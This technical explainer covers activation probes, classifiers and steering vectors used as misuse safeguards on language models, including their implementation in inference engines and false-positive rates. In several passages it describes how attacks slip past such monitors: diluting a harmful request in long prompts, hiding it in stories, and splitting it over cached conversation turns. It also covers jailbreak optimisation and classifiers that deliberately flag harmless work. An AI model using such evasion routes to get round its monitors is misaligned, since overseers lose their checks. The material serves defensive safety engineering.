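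A threshold that works on short prompts can be useless on long ones, because longer prompts are more likely to contain a stray high-scoring token. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, MultiMax wrongly flags about 0.03% of harmless 300-token prompts but 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

### Results on long prompts

The probes failed in much the way this arithmetic predicts. The table gives false-positive rates on harmless prompts and the share of attacks that each classifier missed:

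| Classifier | Short coding prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks in stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 38.14% |
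| Rolling window (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention, long training prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the plain attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and flagged no long harmless prompts. It therefore fired too rarely on long inputs, although they introduce MultiMax as a remedy for attention probes that fire too often on them.

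The selected probe's 3% miss rate on long attacks is a rough estimate. Nearly all the published rates for these attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests that the test set had about 231 prompts and the probe missed seven of them. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 6%.

The linear probe may also have been poorly trained. In a separate test on academic datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, while earlier researchers had reached 0.94 with ordinary logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.) Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for larger probes. Better settings might improve the linear probe on short prompts, but averaging would still dilute a short passage in a long one.

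### Choosing what to minimize

To set thresholds and compare designs, Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into a weighted average. False positives on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on harmless security questions 2. One percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. The weights reflect how rare attacks are and the team's view that occasionally flagging a borderline security question is acceptable.

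The choice of weights changed the ranking. An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With that weighting, the selected probe beat Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.88% to 1.32%). The plain attention probe also beat it, scoring 0.94%, even though it missed 92% of long attacks. Anyone who looks only at the total can easily overlook such a failure on one kind of input. The team raised the weight because the probes were missing too many attacks.

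The totals are also hard to check. Applying the stated weights to the selected probe's published rates gives about 4.2%, not the reported 2.64%, so the calculation must have grouped or weighted the sets in some way that the formula doesn't show.

### Long training prompts, seeds and automated search

The obvious solution is to train on long prompts. An attention probe trained this way had the lowest weighted error of the probes in the table above, but training it cost 22 times as much. The problem was that the whole set of activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to build a pipeline that kept swapping data in and out. If a layer's activation has 4,096 two-byte numbers for each token (an illustrative size, since Gemini's isn't public), the activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8 GB at that layer.

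Training is simple with short prompts. The team saved the activations to disk once and reused them for every design, so experiments ran fast on a small machine. This works for a probe that reads a single layer. Anthropic's probe, which reads every layer, would need far more storage, and Anthropic recommends regenerating activations during training instead.

Training took little compute, so the team also trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. On average, this lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points compared with the median seed, but the typical gain was only 0.3 points. Switching from the mean linear probe to the best design lowered the error by nearly 4 points, so it makes sense to compare designs before trying many seeds. The seed that did best in validation was often far from the best on the test sets, probably because the validation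 data didn't represent the test data well.

The team also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. After trying about 2,500 designs, it found one related to MultiMax with a weighted error of 2.53%. The difference from the selected probe's error wasn't statistically significant. Automated search needs a carefully designed score. When the team used AlphaEvolve to improve jailbreaks, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success.

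### Deferring uncertain cases

The Gemini cascade uses a prompted language model only for inputs in the middle of the probe's score range, so it needs two thresholds. To find them, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every input to the language model. They then move inputs to the probe from both ends of its score range, always choosing those that add the least error per language model call saved. Some of these moves reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

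With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse choice than Flash at every budget. Kramár and colleagues give two figures for the share of prompts deferred at the lowest-error setting, 8% and about 3%. Both are too high to match the cost figure, because a fiftieth of the cost would cover checking only about 2% of prompts of average length. The cost figure may describe a cheaper setting of the cascade.

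The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. For probes, they reflect only the random variation from choosing among seeds, not the uncertainty from small test sets. There is good evidence that the cascade saves money, but it's less certain that it is more accurate than Flash alone.

The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks hidden in stories and 26% of multi-turn attacks. The researchers don't claim to have solved jailbreaks, and they say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. They studied only inputs, mainly in one domain, and consider the results too noisy to recommend a single design.

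### Other studies of probes on unfamiliar data

Other researchers have found large losses even without a change in length. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports probes with more than 98% accuracy on familiar data that lost 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, trained linear probes on 17 of them and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. On Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on the held-out datasets. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

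Many of these datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe can get the right answer by recognizing the dataset. A separate classifier could identify the source of a prompt from Llama's activations 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none improved results by more than 0.7 points. Probes using Llama's activations caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on AI agents, while probes using a small Qwen model's activations caught none. A team therefore can't assume that a probe design tested on one model will work on another.

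More favorable results mostly come from comparing probes with other monitors. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probes on a 70-billion-parameter model did about as well on unfamiliar datasets as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. This is compatible with Fomin's results, because language models also get worse on unfamiliar inputs. *LongGuard* (2026) finds that safety classifiers built from language models pay less attention to an unsafe passage as the harmless text around it grows, and in the Gemini study the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55% of long attacks. Some probes do transfer well. The one in *Legible Failures* (2026), which detects when a model has mixed up facts in its prompt, stayed useful with new vocabulary and new surrounding text.

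The rolling window doesn't always perform best. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested it on conversations about chemical weapons, using a version of AUC that emphasizes low false-positive rates. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rolling window scored 70.1%, compared with 78.9% for Anthropic's design. Exchanges about chemical and biological weapons averaged around 3,000 tokens, so the rolling window's advantage on very long prompts mattered little.

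The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, argue that designs based on a maximum react to isolated technical terms. Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring windows in an exchange and, during training, penalizes uneven scores on harmless exchanges. It scored 81.7%, but adjacent windows overlap, so one striking word can still raise all eight. They acknowledge that long expert conversations full of technical terms remain difficult. They also got better results from the outputs of a model's attention or MLP blocks than from the residual stream, which is the running sum of all the blocks' outputs and is what the Gemini probes use. In the chemical domain, using MLP outputs improved results by 6.6 to 12 points.

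Another easy improvement is to add a short instruction after the user's message and read the activations there. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested this on three open models, again holding out whole datasets. Asking the model to label the input as malicious or benign raised AUC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, where the probe already had little room to improve. Asking for a meaningless label, A or B, worked nearly as well. An added instruction also helped attention and MultiMax probes, but the best wording depended on the probe.

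### A deployment outside Google and Anthropic

*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* gives the clearest example, a set of probes that detect personal data for the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built the probes on a sparse autoencoder, which converts activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of them active at once. Goodfire reports that the probes generalized from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes did, and claims that they cost 15 to 500 times less than language-model judges of similar accuracy.

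These are the vendor's own figures, and the advantage of sparse autoencoders may not carry over to other tasks. Fomin found that they did worse than raw activations on Llama but better on Gemma. In an interview with Latent Space, Goodfire itself discussed why they sometimes do worse. Detecting personal data is also easier than detecting misuse, because customers who type in their phone numbers usually aren't trying to fool the system.

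### Building the test sets and choosing a probe

A team could combine the lessons of these studies as follows:

1. List the ways real inputs will differ from the training data, such as length, number of turns, language, product and jailbreak style. Build a separate test set for each, with both attacks and harmless lookalikes.
2. Make long attacks by inserting short ones at the start, middle and end of long harmless texts. Keep the same texts without the attacks to measure false positives. Remove any prompt whose underlying request is in the training data.
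3. Take training, validation and test data from different sources. If there are several public datasets, hold out each one in turn. Include a few examples of every expected difference in validation, so that it can identify the right seed.
4. Collect at least a few hundred examples per set. The Gemini study seems to have had only 61 harmless multi-turn conversations, so each false alarm changed the rate by 1.6 points.
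5. Train several designs on short prompts, with about ten seeds each. The rolling window is a good first choice if real prompts can be far longer than the training data, and attention if they can't. Reject any design that fails badly on one set before comparing weighted totals.
6. Check whether the probe reacts to superficial features. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) suggests testing for sensitivity to particular tokens, truncating harmless queries and varying the length of the template around a request. Harmless prompts full of technical terms are another useful test.
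7. Train more seeds of the best design and pick one on the validation data. Averaging the scores of three seeds, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does for its attention probe, avoids relying on a noisy validation set.
8. Test the probe with and without deferral, and compare both with the language model alone on every set.
9. Save the chosen probe's scores on representative traffic as a reference for later monitoring. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied a detector that compares a text classifier's recent scores with such a reference. On mixed production traffic, it raised 5.4 times as many false alarms unless he recalibrated it on representative data.

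## Running probes and steering vectors inside an inference engine

Researchers usually read activations with a forward hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen part of the model finishes computing. The hook receives that part's output and can save it, score it with a probe, or add a steering vector and pass the result on. This takes a few lines of code. Inside an engine such as vLLM, the same code can make the model several times slower, give wrong scores, or never run.

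### Why the research code fails

GPUs run a model as a long series of small programs called kernels. If the CPU launches each one separately, the launches take up a noticeable part of every decode step. Engines avoid this with CUDA graphs, which *CoRun* (2026) describes. The engine records the kernels for one step, including the memory addresses they use, and replays them all with a single launch. It records graphs for a set of batch sizes and pads each batch to the next recorded size, so a step with 31 tokens can use the graph for 32. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured a saving of 3.05 ms per step, about 21% of the step time, for a 7-billion-parameter model serving one request on an H100.

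The recording leaves out Python code, so a hook runs once, while the engine records the graph, and every later replay skips it. Engines commonly use graphs for decode but not for prefill, so a hook can work on the prompt and then silently stop when the answer begins. The simple fix is to turn graphs off (eager mode), but this slows inference. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, compared steering a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B in several systems. Two popular research tools, NNsight and TransformerLens, raised inter-token latency over plain vLLM by 154% and 443%. OrigaMI, which adds the operation to the graph as one more kernel, raised it by 1.2%.

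Fused kernels are the next obstacle. They save time by combining several operations without writing the intermediate results to the GPU's main memory. FlashAttention, the usual attention kernel, discards the attention scores this way, so a probe cannot read them. In Blum and colleagues' test, recomputing the scores raised inter-token latency by 22.7%, while a modified kernel that saves only the large scores raised it by 4.9%. A hook can also interfere with fusion by forcing the engine to write out a value it would otherwise keep on the chip. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, found that hooks on the queries and keys slightly changed a small model's output for this reason. Hooks on the residual stream, where many probes and steering vectors work, left the output identical bit for bit.

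Large models are also split across GPUs. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs add up their partial results after each block, so each ends up with the same residual stream. A probe can read it on one GPU, but a steering vector has to be added on all of them or their copies will diverge. Activations inside a block are harder to work with because each GPU has only part of them. With pipeline parallelism, different layers are on different GPUs. Anthropic's linear probe reads every layer, but its score is a sum over layers, so each GPU could compute its share and pass on a single number.

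With continuous batching, the engine puts the tokens of all current requests into one table, with a row for each token. A batch might contain 500 rows from one user's prompt and one row from each of 40 users whose answers are in progress. Research code that adds a vector to the whole table steers the answers of all 41 users. Cooney's *vLLM-Lens*, a vLLM plugin from the UK AI Security Institute, uses the engine's own records to find where each request's tokens begin and end, and edits only the rows of the requests being steered. OrigaMI gives each request a set of on/off bits in a fixed place in memory, which the kernels in the graph can read.

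*FrontierReplay* (2026) describes chunked prefill, in which the engine splits a long prompt into pieces so that other users' answers don't stall. If each step can process 8,192 tokens, a 32,000-token prompt takes at least four steps. A probe that averages inside a hook then computes a separate average at each step. To average over the whole prompt, it has to carry its intermediate results from one step to the next.

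Prefix caching creates a more serious problem for monitoring. Engines keep the keys and values of finished requests in pages of 16 tokens and reuse them when a new request starts with the same text. According to *Adaptive Context Parallelism for Production LLM Serving* (2026), the model then processes only the tokens that aren't in the cache. If a user adds a 300-token message to a 12,000-token conversation, the probe gets activations for roughly the last 300 tokens and none for the rest. If the probe starts from zero at each turn, an attacker can spread a request over several turns and the probe will never combine the evidence.

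Storing the probe's intermediate result with each cached page takes much less compute than turning prefix caching off for monitored requests, which would make the engine recompute the whole conversation at every turn. The same text produces the same activations (apart from rounding), so a result saved during one request is valid for any other that reuses the page.

Steering breaks that last assumption. If one customer's requests are steered and another's aren't, the same system prompt produces different keys and values for each. An engine that shares the cached pages will leak the steering into the second customer's answers, so the cache's lookup key must include the steering settings. OrigaMI doesn't yet support different operations on requests that share a cached prefix.

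Many engines use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. The main model computes activations for every proposed token, including the ones it rejects. If a probe counts the rejected tokens, its score includes text that no user will see. The engine should therefore update the probe's score only after deciding which tokens to keep. A steering vector may also make the draft model's guesses worse, because the draft model learned to predict the unsteered model's output. That would reduce the speedup without making the output wrong.

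The draft model can also do the monitoring. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) append a few trained vectors to the sequence, run the draft layer on them, and classify its output. This adds little work because the draft layer already has its own cache of the conversation. The engine discards the extra entries afterward, so they don't affect drafting. The method and a MultiMax probe both got all 100 test examples right when detecting personal data in documents of 2,048 tokens. MultiMax was about two points more accurate at detecting user prompts that contradict the system prompt for the two larger Qwen models. The method requires a model with a draft layer and hasn't been tested against attackers trying to evade it.

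### Sending out scores instead of activations

A team could avoid some of these problems by copying the activations out of the engine and running the probe elsewhere. The amount of data makes this unattractive. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, four layers, a width of 4,096 and two bytes per value, the activations take up

8,192 × 4 × 4,096 × 2 = 268,435,456 bytes

or about 268 MB. A service with 10 million such requests a day would have to move 2.7 petabytes a day. If the probe runs on the GPU and sends out one four-byte score per request, the total is 40 MB.

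The connection between GPU and CPU also has limited bandwidth. Yu and colleagues pushed their system past that limit by exporting activations from 325 places in a model during prefill, and processing took 6.7 to 8.3 times as long as without the exports. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. Exporting from a small set of places added 13% to 32% to the processing time. OrigaMI keeps the computation on the GPU and sends out only the results, typically a few bytes per request, when the GPU and CPU synchronize anyway.

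A probe on the GPU needs some memory for each request, and the amount depends on how it combines token scores. A running average with exponentially fading weights, like the one in Anthropic's probe, needs only one stored number:

m_t = (1 − α) · m_{t−1} + α · z_t

where z_t is the new token's score and α sets how fast old scores fade. The past enters only through m_{t−1}. An exact average over the last 16 tokens follows

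m_t = m_{t−1} + (z_t − z_{t−16}) / 16

To drop the oldest score, the system has to know what it was, so it needs a buffer of 16 scores.

The rolling-window probe that Google DeepMind selected for Gemini has ten heads and windows of ten tokens. It stores a score and a weight per token and head, or 200 numbers, plus the highest window score so far for each head. At four bytes each, these numbers take up less than 1 KB per request. The difficulty is managing the buffer, which has to stay at a fixed address for the CUDA graph, move with the request if the engine pauses it, and start empty when another request takes its place.

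### vLLM's built-in extraction

From version 0.18.0, vLLM can export activations without a plugin. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that the feature was meant for training draft models, many of which take the main model's activations as input. vLLM's developers didn't want to slow down users who don't need it, so they built it almost entirely out of existing parts:

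1. vLLM already passes activations from chosen layers to draft models. The feature adds a dummy draft model to receive them.
2. The dummy model does no computation and simply writes the activations into its own KV cache.
3. A connector, which vLLM normally uses to move cache data between machines, saves them to disk or sends them elsewhere.

The activations are stored in the same kind of pages as ordinary keys and values, so chunked prefill and prefix caching work without special handling. However, the activations take up cache memory. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, 8 key-value heads and vectors of length 128, so its keys and values take 144 KiB per token. Storing four layers of activations adds 32 KiB, or 22%.

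At release, the feature wasn't suitable for live monitoring. It saved activations only for the prompt, and its only connector wrote files to disk and made the engine wait for each write. It supported multiple GPUs only within a single machine. Schmitt-Ulms expected faster connectors to follow.

Teams often generate a probe's training data with Hugging Face's Transformers library, but Schmitt-Ulms warns that small differences between the library's activations and vLLM's can cause bugs. A team can avoid this mismatch by training its probe on activations from the inference engine that will serve the model.

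### Four tools compared

Several open-source tools go further than the built-in feature: vLLM Hook from IBM Research, EasySteer from Zhejiang University, and Yu and colleagues' DMI-Lib from the University of Maryland.

| Tool | Mechanism | Steering? | Overhead its developers report | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Hook | Version 1 adds reading or steering to the CUDA graphs; version 0 used Python hooks | Yes | 1% to 1.5% in two small demonstrations | Developer kit, rewritten for version 1 |
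| vLLM-Lens | PyTorch hooks; copies activations to CPU memory | Yes | About 20% when reading one layer | Research tool; runs across several machines |
| EasySteer | Wraps each layer of the model in vLLM | Yes | 6.5% to 12.3% of throughput when steering all layers | Research tool with a newer, faster mode |
| DMI-Lib | Copies activations to a GPU buffer within the graph; a separate thread exports them | No | 0.4% to 6.8% offline, about 6% online | Research system tested on models up to 14 billion parameters |

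These percentages can't be used to rank the tools, because each group measured a different task. DMI-Lib's online test exported every layer's activations, which is far more than a probe needs. vLLM-Lens read a single layer of a 30-billion-parameter model, but for every token.

vLLM Hook has changed the most. Yu and colleagues found it unusable even at one request per second, with a time to first token 10 to 15 times that of plain vLLM. They were testing version 0, which made the engine wait while it copied activations and couldn't use CUDA graphs. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, say that version 1 keeps the graphs by default and adds only a small decoding overhead, but they don't give a figure. The demonstrations in the table come from slides about the earlier version, Ko and Chen's *vLLM.hook* (2026). In one, a detector for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's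 input) lengthened a run from 1.060 to 1.072 seconds, compared with 1.153 when a language model did the checking.

The same slides cite a survey of more than 600 papers from six AI conferences, in which vLLM's built-in extraction reaches 12.23% "programmability" and vLLM Hook 100%. The slides don't define the term or explain how IBM chose the papers. "Programmability" is most naturally read as the share of published methods that each tool could support in principle. The figures don't show that anyone ran those methods in vLLM Hook, or how fast they would be. The lower figure still suggests that most methods in this literature need more than vLLM's built-in extraction.

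EasySteer's figures need a closer look. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, report the following throughput in tokens per second for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one A6000 GPU:

| | Many requests, up to 128 tokens | Many requests, up to 2,048 tokens | One request, up to 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10,248 | 7,563 | 67.8 |
| One layer | 9,194 (−10.3%) | 7,244 (−4.2%) | 60.6 (−10.6%) |
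| All 28 layers | 8,991 (−12.3%) | 7,074 (−6.5%) | 53.3 (−21.3%) |
| Three vectors on all layers | 8,307 (−18.9%) | 6,854 (−9.4%) | 44.4 (−34.4%) |

The baseline looks slow. At 67.8 tokens per second, each token takes about 15 ms, although this GPU can read all the model's weights in about 5 ms. Their sample code turns CUDA graphs off, and the baseline probably ran without them too. If so, the percentages understate the loss compared with vLLM in its normal configuration. EasySteer has since gained a mode that uses CUDA graphs. Blum and colleagues found that adding a single vector in this mode has about as little overhead as in OrigaMI, but more complex steering falls back to a slower mode that can reduce throughput by up to 39%.

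OrigaMI's design best fits a production probe because it computes the score inside the graph and sends out only that score. Across nine methods and four models with up to 123 billion parameters, it reduced throughput by 1.84% on average. Operators can switch a method off in microseconds, whereas restarting vLLM to remove one took 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model. But OrigaMI is a prototype. It doesn't stop one method's code from overwriting another's memory, and someone has to place the hooks by hand for each new model architecture.

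Low overhead also depends on keeping the probe small. Blum and colleagues found that running sparse autoencoders, the technique behind Rakuten's probes, raised inter-token latency by 2.6% to 9.1% for one layer and by 13.5% to 42.8% for five. On a 70-billion-parameter model, five autoencoders used 11.5 GB of memory on each GPU, leaving less for the KV cache.

A team that maintains its own engine may do best to copy OrigaMI's design for the one probe it needs. A team that relies on vLLM could start with vLLM Hook v1, after measuring its overhead. Either way, the code will depend on parts of the engine that change between releases, so the team should pin the engine's version and rerun its tests at every upgrade. A basic test is to send the same prompts alone, in a mixed batch, in chunks and with a warm cache, and check that the scores agree within a small tolerance.

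### What steering costs

Adding a steering vector takes almost no arithmetic. The model in EasySteer's test has 28 layers of width 1,536, so steering all of them takes about 43,000 additions per token. The model needs about 3 billion operations per token, so the increase is about 0.0014%. The measured throughput loss of 6.5% to 12.3% is several thousand times larger. It comes from the extra Python code and kernel launches, and from reading and writing the activations one more time. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on serving, a 6.5% loss would add about $70 million a year for the same traffic.

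*On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) points out that steering's low computational overhead is a weak argument for using it, because the alternatives also add little computation. A 100-token system prompt takes up about 2.4% of the cache in a 4,096-token context and adds well under 1% to the computation. With prefix caching, all users can share one cached copy of the prompt.

| | Cost at run time | Changes to the engine | Main weakness |
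|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Almost no arithmetic, but often lost throughput | Custom code in the forward pass | Can distort answers |
| System prompt | A few hundred tokens of shared cache | None | Users may override it |
| LoRA adapter | Small if separate, none if merged into the weights | None for engines that support adapters | Needs training data and a training run |
| Full fine-tuning | None | None | Slow to revise or undo |

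System prompts are also often more effective. Wu cites AxBench, which tests whether a method can make a model bring up a given concept. Steering methods did worse on it than asking for the concept in the prompt. Steering may have an advantage when users try to get around the instruction. Wu reports that steering vectors trained with one method to suppress a concept withstood jailbreaks that defeated a prompt.

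If a team wants to add the same vector to every token for every user, it may not need any steering software. Adding a constant vector after a layer is mathematically the same as adding a bias to that layer's last matrix multiplication, so the team can store the vector with the model's weights. However, it can then no longer steer only some requests.

The damage steering can do to a model's answers is harder to fix through engineering. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a vector for happiness made a model tell someone whose dog had died that the loss was "a very special and joyful occasion." Their measurements show both gains and losses. On a test of truthfulness, one method raised Llama 3.1 8B's multiple-choice accuracy from 50.6% to 62.7% and also raised its fluency score. Another raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on open questions from 27.2% to 33.4%, but lowered its fluency score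 from 3.9 to 3.1. A set of vectors meant to shorten reasoning raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.6% to 82.3% with 40% fewer tokens, but the same technique lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 90.3% to 88.5%.

The result also depends on how strongly the vector is applied. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that several groups have found steering fragile to changes in strength, and that a fixed strength often works poorly across different inputs. To find a good strength, a team usually has to generate full answers at many settings. Trying five strengths at each of ten layers makes 50 combinations. The team then has to test the best of them for lost capabilities and unnecessary refusals, as it would a newly trained model.

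Conditional steering limits the damage by leaving most requests unsteered. In a version that Blum and colleagues implemented, the system compares the activations at layer 12 with a reference vector for harmful requests and adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23 only if the two are similar enough. This is effectively a probe that triggers steering, so it inherits the probe's false positives. A team should ask whether steering is better than having the probe block the request or send it to a second classifier, which leaves the model's answers intact.

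### Whether anyone steers models in production

No public source appears to document a developer using steering vectors as a safeguard on production traffic. Blum and colleagues cite deployments to show demand for such methods, but those deployments, including Google DeepMind's and Rakuten's probes, only read activations. The closest public case is a May 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic let people talk for a day to a version of Claude steered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Companies don't have to disclose how they control their models, so unpublished uses may exist.

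Ko and colleagues make the best case for steering in production, which is that it is fast. When a deployed model has a fault, retraining it takes time and taking it offline disrupts everyone who depends on it. An operator could apply a steering vector at once and easily remove it when the retrained model is ready. This is plausible for a narrow fault with a well-tested vector. However, a team in a hurry has little time to find the right strength or check for side effects, and it can usually change the system prompt even faster.

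## Setting the threshold: false positives on production traffic

Once a classifier or probe runs within its budget, the team has to choose its threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but interrupts more harmless work.

### Why most flags are wrong

The share of flags that are right (the precision) depends on three quantities. The prevalence π is the share of exchanges that are truly harmful, where an exchange is one request with its answer. The detection rate d is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags, and f is the false-positive rate. Correct flags make up πd of all traffic and false alarms make up (1 − π)f, so

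precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The denominator is the flag rate, the share of all traffic on which the classifier fires, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose a service handles a billion exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 0.05% of all exchanges, the rate Anthropic reports for its 2026 system. (The other numbers are invented.) The classifier raises 500,000 flags a day, and 950 of them, or 0.19%, are correct. It flags about 525 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it catches.

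Developers don't publish how common harmful requests are, and they may not know. But most flags are wrong even if harm is 100 times as common as in the example:

| Harmful exchanges a day | Caught | Share of the 500,000 flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 0.19% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 1.9% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 19% |

A better detection rate would hardly improve precision. Catching all 1,000 harmful exchanges in the first row would raise it only to 0.20%. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

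When harm is this rare, false positives are much easier to measure than misses. The false-positive rate is practically equal to the flag rate (0.0499% and 0.0500% in the example), so a team can estimate it without labeling any traffic. But a million random exchanges contain one harmful exchange on average, so no practical sample of traffic is large enough to measure the detection rate. Teams estimate that from red-teamers' attacks instead, so the threshold depends on two datasets that have little in common.

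For its 2025 classifiers, Anthropic tried many combinations of input and output classifier thresholds and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within three limits. The false-positive rate could exceed the unguarded model's by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. On single-turn WildChat requests, the total false-positive rate could be at most 5%.

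A team can instead minimize a weighted sum of error rates, but the weights are hard to interpret without the base rate. For its Gemini probes, Google DeepMind weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. With those weights, one missed attack in the example above would still count as much as 100,000 false alarms.

### Sessions and sample sizes

A flag rate looks very different per session than per exchange. If every exchange has an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one flag in a session of 100 exchanges is

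1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Flags on real traffic are correlated. A nurse who asks about drug doses will probably ask a follow-up question, and the classifier processes the earlier messages again each time. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns Anthropic's API customers that resending a blocked request triggers the block again, because the content is still in the conversation. If flags come in groups of ten, the same 0.05% affects only about 0.5% of sessions but disrupts each of them much more.

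The other common difficulty is that tests use too few examples. To distinguish a flag rate p₁ from another rate p₂, with 5% significance and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a team needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

exchanges for each version of the system. For 0.05% and 0.1%, this comes to about 47,000. With 5,000 exchanges each, the team would expect 2.5 flags from one version and 5 from the other, and chance could easily hide or reverse the difference.

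A service with 10 million exchanges a day collects 47,000 exchanges in seven minutes, but that sample isn't representative of a week's traffic. The formula also assumes that flags are independent. If they come in groups of ten, the team needs roughly ten times as many exchanges, or it can sample just one from each user. Detecting the same difference within a small group of users takes far more traffic. If biologists send 0.1% of all exchanges, the team needs 47 million exchanges per version.

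### Reading Anthropic's published rates

Anthropic has published more of these rates than other developers, but they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Subject of the classifiers | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 points (2025) | Rise in refusals over the model without classifiers | Chemical weapons | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
| 1.74% (2025) | False positives | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude.ai |
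| 0.073% | Queries refused by a later implementation of the 2025 design | Same four kinds of weapon | First week after deployment |
| 0.05% (2026) | Flag rate | Same four kinds of weapon | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |
| Under 5% (2026) | Sessions in which a safeguard triggers | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Claude Fable 5 |

In its summary for general readers, Anthropic compares the first figure with the fourth and reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. The two measurements can't support that claim, because the 0.38-point rise amounts to 19 of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic noted when it first announced the result that the rise wasn't statistically significant. The figure also counts conversations, which can contain many queries, and it comes from a classifier that covers only chemical weapons.

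The 0.05% is a share of queries, measured from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, where the system ran on real traffic without acting on its decisions. A fairer comparison is with the 0.073% that Anthropic measured for its own implementation of the older design, which makes the drop about a third. This comparison is still rough because the two systems protected different models in different periods.

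The 1.74% comes from classifiers built with the same method as the chemical-weapons classifiers, but with rules that covered all four kinds of weapon. The broader coverage probably explains much of the difference, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because one is a rate and the other is an increase.

The figures "0.05% of queries" and "under 5% of sessions" describe different safeguards, so neither can be used to check the other. The first describes weapons classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second describes a new set that Anthropic introduced six months later for Claude Fable 5, which extended the earlier classifiers to cover more. The calculation above turns one figure into almost exactly the other, but this is a coincidence.

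### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. When one of Fable 5's classifiers fires, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers as a fallback and the user sees a notice. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, meaning here the use of Claude's answers to train a competing model.

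According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately makes its cyber classifiers fire on some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls these extra requests a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The aim is for a minor jailbreak to unlock requests in the margin but not the dangerous ones beyond it. In biology, the margin covered almost all of the subject.

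Many of Fable 5's false positives were therefore intentional. If Anthropic trains a classifier to catch all virology, the classifier is working as designed when it flags a student's virology homework. Better training data can correct a classifier's mistakes, but Anthropic would have to change its policy to stop flagging the homework.

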